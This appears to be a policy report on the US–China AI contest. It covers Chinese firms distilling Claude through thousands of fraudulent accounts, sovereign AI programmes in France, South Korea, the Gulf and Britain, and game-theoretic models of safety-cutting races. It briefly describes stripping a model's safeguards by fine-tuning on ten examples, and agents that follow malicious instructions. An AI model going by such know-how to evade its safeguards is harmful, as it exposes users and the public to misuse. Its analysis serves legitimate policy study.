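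Outsiders often improve published models for free. The technology executive Alvin Graylin told DW that open source lets Chinese developers enlist programmers around the world to test and improve their models.

Chinese developers also give up less revenue by publishing their models, because they earn far less than American ones. 80,000 Hours points out that publishing also keeps their revenue low, since it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, leaves open whether the strategy is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. If it is mostly necessity, developers should start to close their models as they gain chips and paying customers.

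Some of the largest Chinese companies already keep some models closed. Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, only as a service, and ByteDance has kept its leading Doubao models closed. But there has not yet been a general retreat from open weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was open-weight in October 2026, and 80,000 Hours wrote late that year that most Chinese developers still open-source their best models.

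The leading American developers have more to lose from releasing their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling access to their models. If either published its best weights, any cloud company could sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it. The developer could also no longer cut off a customer who used the model for hacking. Meta is a partial exception. On 10 August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

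Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that this leaves Western companies with no lawful way to train their own models on the best American ones, so they build on Chinese open-weight models, which may themselves have learned from American models without permission. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and start-ups like those it invests in would benefit from looser terms.

### Who uses Chinese models

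Chinese open-weight models reportedly accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many companies' models through one account. Its customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers of AI models.

The platform misses most of the ways people use AI. It excludes conversations in ChatGPT's own app and contracts that large companies sign directly with developers, which makes American models look less popular than they are. It also excludes models that people run on their own machines, which has the opposite effect. 80,000 Hours puts ByteDance's chatbot at about 380 million monthly users and ChatGPT at more than twice as many weekly users.

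A large share of activity can also bring in a small share of the money. Suppose that activity is measured in tokens and that Chinese models cost a fifth as much per token as the others. Their share of spending would then be

(66 / 5) / (66 / 5 + 34) ≈ 28%

If they were 17 times cheaper, the largest difference the Center for a New American Security reports, the share would be about 10%.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Many of the forwarded requests came through routing services similar to OpenRouter, although there were probably too few to change the overall picture.

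The forwarded requests included names, passwords and company documents. One customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person. Customers who ran downloaded copies of the models on their own servers were not exposed in this way.

### How distillation works

In distillation, the model that writes the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Suppose the teacher responds to a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

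L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the total, while one with a 50% chance adds only 0.7. The student therefore becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. Pre-training uses the same formula, but on text that mostly comes from people.

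A developer that distils its own model has an advantage over an outsider because it can see the probability the teacher model assigned to every possible token, while an outsider usually sees only the tokens the model produced.

Distillation also works better when the student model first tries a problem and the teacher model then corrects the attempt. Alibaba compared this method with copying finished answers, using its own Qwen3 models as teacher and student. The student scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition when trained with corrections and 55.0% when it only copied answers. Training with corrections took about a tenth of the computing power that reinforcement learning would have needed.

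Distillation has many ordinary uses. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions (CNAS, 2026). OpenAI offers tools that let business customers use distillation to train custom versions of its models. Customers therefore have an authorised way to build custom models from American ones, but it is more limited than the one Sequoia wants.

Distillation works best on skills that the teacher model can demonstrate, such as writing code, using software tools and reasoning through a problem. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than Chinese companies collected. The teacher model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model, and Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help its developer reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if few of the exchanges concern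 those subjects.

A student model still needs a strong base model to start from, and distillation doesn't provide the chips to train one or to serve customers. The student learns only what the prompts draw out of the teacher model. The teacher also has to be available first, so a developer that relied on copying alone would always be behind, though perhaps not far behind. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

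### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to distil frontier models, and that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax eleven days later of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, according to the dates in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. It accused Alibaba in June and published new figures in September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the seven developers named in the September report: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

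Anthropic counts exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply. The daily averages below follow from its totals.

| Published | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
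| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | June and July | Over 3.4 million | 56,000 |

The two Alibaba totals overlap, so they can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June figure took place in May and early June, at least 122 million would remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba used Claude much more after Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic found traffic it had missed in June.

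The totals overstate the amount of training data. They seem to include requests that Chinese companies forwarded to Claude to serve their own customers, and Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude for its own engineering work. Attribution can also be difficult, because some of the accounts Anthropic links to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too.

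Google has reported a much smaller case, an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies, all of which except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's reports. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic had gone further in June, alleging that Beijing was complicit.

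In the advisory, the agencies claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report includes only one case involving Fable or the related Mythos models, which Infobae described as an attempt by Zhipu. Anthropic may have left the Moonshot case out of the examples it selected for the report. However, Fable 5 had been public for only weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training.

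Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The embassy had denied similar claims earlier in the year, when the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments (TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*).

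*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's AI industry research institute. He says distillation is a common technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder to protect its market position. How common the technique is has no bearing on whether Alibaba opened thousands of accounts under false identities. His accusation about market position is stronger, since Anthropic would gain from the penalties it has asked Congress to impose.

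American companies have lobbied the government instead of suing. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Suing would also be awkward for Anthropic, because music publishers are suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. One claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic says that training was fair use. The cases differ because Anthropic's complaint about distillation also concerns fraud and broken terms of service.

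### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month gap it would expect from computing power alone. Other analysts give distillation a smaller role. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese technical papers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns described in Anthropic's February report very mixed. It notes that most distillation uses a model to clean up and refine existing data, which several companies' models can do.

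Sequoia thinks Chinese developers have strong researchers and good base models of their own, but that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong base model to a near-frontier one. This fits how distillation works, and it means a small part of the training could account for much of the final performance.

The American agencies call distillation the core of Chinese development, but most of the published evidence concerns the requests Chinese companies sent to American models. Server logs can show that Alibaba collected millions of answers. To measure how much those answers improved Qwen, someone would have to train the same model with and without them. The agencies' judgement is also not fully independent of the American companies', since Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly promoted the investigation.

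The history of the lag suggests that distillation only partly explains why Chinese models are so close to American ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, and the agencies date the distillation campaigns only from late 2024, so Chinese models were already close before the campaigns began. In 2026 the reported number of exchanges rose steeply, while the measured lag stayed at roughly four to eight months. Distillation may have kept Chinese developers from falling further behind as American developers added computing power, but it did not clearly shorten the lag.

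### Limits on who may use American models

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Some companies comply with this rule, but others get access through resellers, who open new accounts as fast as Anthropic closes existing ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Anthropic tries to detect distillers by looking for large numbers of similar requests across linked accounts. It has tightened checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that resellers exploit most, and it withholds Claude's full reasoning from users. It also shares information about distillation with OpenAI and Google, although it thinks antitrust law makes this harder than it should be.

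The September advisory suggested a more controversial defence, in which a provider would subtly change its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

The White House promised in April to share information about distillation and help companies coordinate, which left Lawfare "underwhelmed". In June a presidential memorandum required agencies to work with companies on protecting their models. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face warned against sweeping restrictions and argued that the law should deal with unauthorised copying without burdening ordinary distillation. These companies sell chips and cloud services or publish open models, so they benefit when many developers can build on each other's work.

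Developers restrict their strongest cyber models more tightly, allowing only vetted organisations to use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted access to Mythos and Fable because it feared that China and other blacklisted countries could use them. Anthropic responded by switching both models off worldwide, probably because it had no quick way to tell which customers the rule covered. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that official concern about hackers delayed the public release of the latest American models by several weeks.

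American efforts to ban Chinese models have mostly dealt with government use. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and members of Congress later proposed keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, but the listing doesn't stop private American companies from using Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba sued two weeks later, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

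Supporters of wider bans cite security risks. The Washington Times (2026) describes a report that warns of dependence on cheap Chinese models and says agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That is a good reason to keep such agents out of sensitive systems. But a general ban would be hard to enforce because copies of the weights are already on computers around the world.

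### Protecting a lead or losing customers

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation. If so, blocking distillation should lengthen the American lead. The company's own experience offers some support. It saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is closed to the public. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, but found the defences too strong and moved to Opus 4.6, which is about four months older and so leaves a copier further behind.

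Gomes (2026) argues the opposite in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He says people who lose access to a supervised service keep using AI through unofficial channels, models on their own computers or providers outside Western rules, where nobody is watching for misuse. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is about employees getting around workplace rules, so it is weaker evidence of how whole countries respond to export restrictions.

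Customers have many alternatives. Akimitsu puts the concentration index for the use of frontier models at about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine providers of equal size. The June shutdown also gave foreign businesses a reason to prefer weights they can keep, because no government can switch off a model that runs on their own servers.

The number of customers a company loses by restricting access depends on whom it excludes. Anthropic gives up little by refusing customers inside China, because the Chinese government already bars foreign companies from offering unregistered models to the public there. Measures against industrial copying also affect few ordinary users if detection is accurate. A rule that makes access depend on nationality, or leads a company to shut off a model worldwide, gives many more people a reason to switch to a Chinese model.

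Restricting access to the most dangerous abilities may be justified even if it drives customers away, because it gives defenders time. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. If that lag holds, vetted users of a new American cyber model have about half a year to find and repair flaws before attackers can download something comparable.

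## What countries outside the United States and China can build

American restrictions give other countries a reason to build their own AI. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. "Sovereign AI" usually means a state's effort to gain that control, over either models or the computing power to run them. By late 2026 no country outside the United States and China had trained a frontier model, though a few had trained respectable ones on a few thousand chips.

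### The price of entry

A frontier training run already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper also cites a projection of $1–3 billion per model by late 2027. Epoch's figure counts only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses up, but a country without a cluster must pay for the whole cluster before it can start.

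For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Woodward and Rogoyski give a price of $3–5 billion and a power supply of 130–180 megawatts. If the chips were Nvidia H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, matching Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 would take

5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about five months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a cluster of this size is a minimum.

Two papers support the power figure. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), so 12,500 of them would need about 128 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads raise that to 145 megawatts at the efficiency of the largest cloud companies, or 180 at the world average. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) estimates about 150 megawatts, or 200 with newer chips.

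The price looks too low for a complete site. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which uses data from Epoch AI and Nvidia, puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $35–60 billion. At that rate, 130–180 megawatts would cost about $5–11 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski's own figure of nearly $40 billion for a gigawatt site implies $5–7 billion. Their lower estimate comes mainly from a consultancy and may cover little beyond the chips. Epoch AI's estimate of $6.4 billion for Huawei's 170-megawatt Horinger site also fits the higher range.

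Few national programmes come near this. Singapore has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The table compares some clusters by number of chips, although the chips differ in speed.

| Cluster | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, each national team | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 | Promised for the second half of 2026 |
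| France, Mistral | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell | Trained Mistral Large 4 |
| Japan, ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | Open to users since January 2025 |
| UAE, first phase of Stargate | About 100,000 Nvidia GB300 | Due in 2026 |
| EU, each "gigafactory" | About 100,000 | Planned |
| United States, Colossus 2 | About 550,000 | Operating |

The EU hopes to build four or five gigafactories. All of them together would have about as many chips as Colossus 2 has now.

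### France: a model trained from scratch

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it 38 points on its general index and called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 42 with a third as many parameters as Large 4. The leading American models were even further ahead, and on the November version of the index, the best Chinese model trailed Anthropic's by 18 points.

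Large 4 also costs more to run than some of its Chinese rivals. Artificial Analysis paid $1.13 per task for it at the list price, compared with $0.25 for GLM-5.3-Flash and $0.13 for MiMo.

Large 4's best result was in cybersecurity. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost nothing because they refused the tasks, so the ranking partly reflects willingness to attempt them. On a second cybersecurity test, Large 4 scored 16% and Astra scored 37%.

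Mistral trained Large 4 on only 3,800 chips in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. If those chips ran for 100 days at 40% of the B200's rated speed, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than GPT-4 took but only 6% of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A company with a few thousand chips can evidently build a useful model, but Mistral's result gives no sign that it can catch the leaders that way.

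### South Korea: a contest among developers

South Korea's government launched a competition in June 2025 to develop a national foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage.

In January 2026 South Korea's sovereign AI project dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, because the company had fine-tuned existing foreign models instead of training one from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. It also dropped NC AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that both companies declined to compete for the vacant place. A start-up called Motif Technologies took it.

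Motif then built the strongest model, but the government eliminated it, citing weaker scores for usability. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG AI Research at 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. It ranked tenth in the world. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so a score of 38 was enough to make Mistral's model the best from outside the United States and China.

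The scoring rules gave little weight to a technical lead. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). If the government awarded those points in proportion to the index, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points, less than the five-point gap between the best and worst teams in the user evaluation.

None of the three surviving teams could have met the 95% target in August. The best team's score was less than 80% of Motif's, and nine models ranked above Motif.

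This is unsurprising given the hardware. The government values its support for the three teams at 120 billion won for six months, or about $80 million at 1,500 won to the dollar. Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) puts the support at about 1,000 B200s. The cost suggests that each team gets 1,000, at about $6 per chip-hour, because if all three shared that many, the rent would exceed the price of buying the chips within about three months. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 B200s could do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-4.

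By September the government was questioning the contest's design. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon promised to complete the contest but also wanted Korea to pursue a frontier model. His ministry was reportedly considering a special company to build one. A single company would have all the chips, whereas the contest divides them among teams and then discards some of the teams' work. But the company would still need many times the current budget.

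### The Gulf: energy and capital for chips

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Its largest domestic project is a campus near Abu Dhabi with room for five gigawatts of data centres. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts could hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to an estimate in Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*.

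The UAE attracts American companies because it can build power supply quickly, as state-backed companies plan the generation, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that Stargate's first gigawatt, at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now. A $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, is meant to supply one gigawatt around the clock.

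In return, the UAE gets chips. The first shipment for the campus had arrived by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The Emirati ambassador in Washington said his country was "not hedging" and had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The US government lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. This permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the government extends it.

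Saudi Arabia made a similar deal on weaker terms. Its state-backed company Humain plans more than $100 billion of investment and 2,200 megawatts of data centres, but it buys chips under a licence that the US government can revoke.

War has weakened the Gulf's case as a safe place for data centres. Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. Six months later Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). The National reports that the UAE is now redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities and air defences. Spreading the chips out protects them but makes them less useful for large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

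Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that sovereignty is a spectrum and that the Gulf gains autonomy by making itself part of America's computing system. American companies would find it costly to abandon sites that large. So far, though, the Gulf has mainly gained buildings, chips and shares in American developers. The UAE has its own open-weight models, the Falcon family, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate's first phase, so the country's largest cluster may not train Emirati models.

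### The United Kingdom: testing and hosting

Britain has focused on testing what other countries' models can do. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break through the network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. In 41 tasks based on recent browser flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes.

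Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and the staff for it cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which many countries could afford. A government can use this testing to learn how soon attackers will have a given ability, but it would still need a model to defend itself with.

A country that hosts a laboratory such as Google DeepMind can still lose access to its models, because the laboratory's owner is subject to American law. The American order that shut down Anthropic's best models in June 2026 covered the company's own foreign employees. A similar order to Google could bar British researchers in London from using a model they had helped build.

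### When access ended

That order is the clearest example of the risk that sovereign programmes try to avoid. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States. Officials worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

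Businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning, including those that had bought access through a large cloud company. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order at first made no exceptions for allies. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

The direct damage was limited because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, and Fable 5 had been public for only days. Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July, according to Fortune (2026). The episode mattered more as a precedent, since the American government had shown it could act within days and without published criteria.

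Access to the most capable models of 2026 was also uneven when no order was in force. Before the shutdown, Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 200 organisations, including the American government (NDTV Profit, *Explained*, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations on a list and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

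Limits on access to closed models affected cyber defenders outside the United States. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, told Journal du Net in *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that some customers couldn't get closed models for cyber defence, or could use them only in very limited ways. He was promoting a competing product, but the refusals in the cyber tests of Large 4 support his claim.

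### A shared allied project

Countries that can't afford to build frontier models alone might be able to do so together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs at a few heavily secured sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Members would join to get advanced chips.

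Belfield argued that such a project would be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. He also expected costs to make it necessary, since a training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise.

American companies have since proved better at raising money than this argument assumes. After Anthropic's record stock market listing, Washington has little financial reason to share control. The June order also weakens the proposal, because partners in an American-led project would be no safer from a sudden cut-off unless they had a right to hold copies of the weights, along with chips to run them on.

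Allies could instead pool their resources without the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny others GPS in a crisis. But Galileo needed to work only about as well as GPS, which changes slowly. An allied AI project would have to keep up with developers whose training costs have been more than tripling each year. Its members would also have to put most of their chips in one place, and each government would prefer to host the site.

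Some allies can bargain with more than money. ASML in the Netherlands and the memory makers in South Korea supply products that American chip companies can't replace. Their governments might gain more by using that position to negotiate guaranteed access to American models than by building a joint model that arrives late. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiated guarantees, though these depend on the next administration's willingness to keep them.

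### Adapting open-weight models

Most countries that want their own AI start from a model that someone else has published. Fine-tuning one for a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, by Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimate, and computers to run such models for government and essential services cost tens to low hundreds of millions. Mistral planned compressed versions of Large 4 that run on four to eight Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. Eight B300s cost about $320,000, at about $40,000 each.

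Gomes argues that much of the world has no alternative. He cites a 2024 study that found only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and only 30 had regions with AI chips. The study counted 49 such regions in the United States and China together and 52 in all other countries.

Adapting existing models also becomes more practical over time. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so it falls more than twentyfold in three years. A country that adapts last year's model can use it for many tasks, including much of the routine work of cyber defence, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, concludes that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI they can get.

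However, a country that adapts a model becomes responsible for its safety. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The country could also lose access to new models. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future models abroad, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and have computers to run them, rather than count on downloading a model later.

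South Korea's rules penalize building on foreign models, and Naver lost its place for doing so. Requiring teams to train from scratch gives Korean engineers experience they couldn't get any other way, but it also uses scarce chips to reproduce abilities already available in models that anyone can download.

### Dependence on foreign chips

Critics of sovereign AI say it mostly replaces one American supplier with another. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of the national projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Woodward and Rogoyski report its conclusion that countries building data centres to escape American cloud companies mainly shift their exposure to another layer of American technology. Mistral, the Korean teams and the Gulf states all rely on Nvidia. Upstage is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, but the Korean government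 still provides its support as Nvidia chips.

The objection is right about independence, but some kinds of dependence are more dangerous than others. Access to a model on a foreign company's servers can end within hours. Chips and model weights in a country's own data centre keep working after suppliers stop providing them. An embargo would hurt gradually, as the chips aged and foreign models improved, giving a government years to negotiate or find another supplier.

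This protection depends on who controls the machines. Clancy and Naugle suggest measuring sovereignty as the share of a nation's AI computing power that comes from sovereign sources. Stargate UAE shows how hard that share would be to calculate. The site is Emirati and G42 is building it. But if OpenAI and Oracle operate it, an order from Washington to those companies could stop the work there as quickly as the June order stopped Fable, while Mistral's 3,800 chips would keep running.

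## Why a race could lower safety: the formal models

Sovereign AI programmes add competitors to a field that the US and Chinese governments already treat as a contest. Game theorists have tried to work out when the fear of losing would make a developer less careful. Their models are too simple to predict what OpenAI or DeepSeek will do, but they show which assumptions the worry about safety depends on.

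### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

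A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s. It can also overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. It lets the leader win if

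(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

In the paper's formula, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 at e = 0.5 and 0.2 at e = 1, so the chance of a disaster is 60% and 80% respectively. The leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

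The trailing team affects the result even though it loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the trailing team's safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.2 in the example with e = 0.5. This makes the two teams' scores equal, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

The race is bad for the teams too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) shows that each team's expected payoff, before it knows how capable it is, is proportional to the winner's average safety. All the teams would therefore gain from an agreement to take full precautions, if they could trust each other to keep it.

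### More teams and more information

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on ability and the less a team gains by skimping on safety. The table shows the chance of a disaster at e = 1 and µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
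| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own, each of five has only a 20% chance of winning, so it has less to lose from being careless. When they know everyone's, the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own would be, so the leader has more reason to skimp on safety.

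However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows its rival is close can see that cutting corners on safety could win the race. In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity between teams is low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% when teams know every team's capability and 56% when each knows only its own.

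### How much luck matters

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, whereas real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the team with the higher score a probability of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's probability of winning is 55% at m = 1 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

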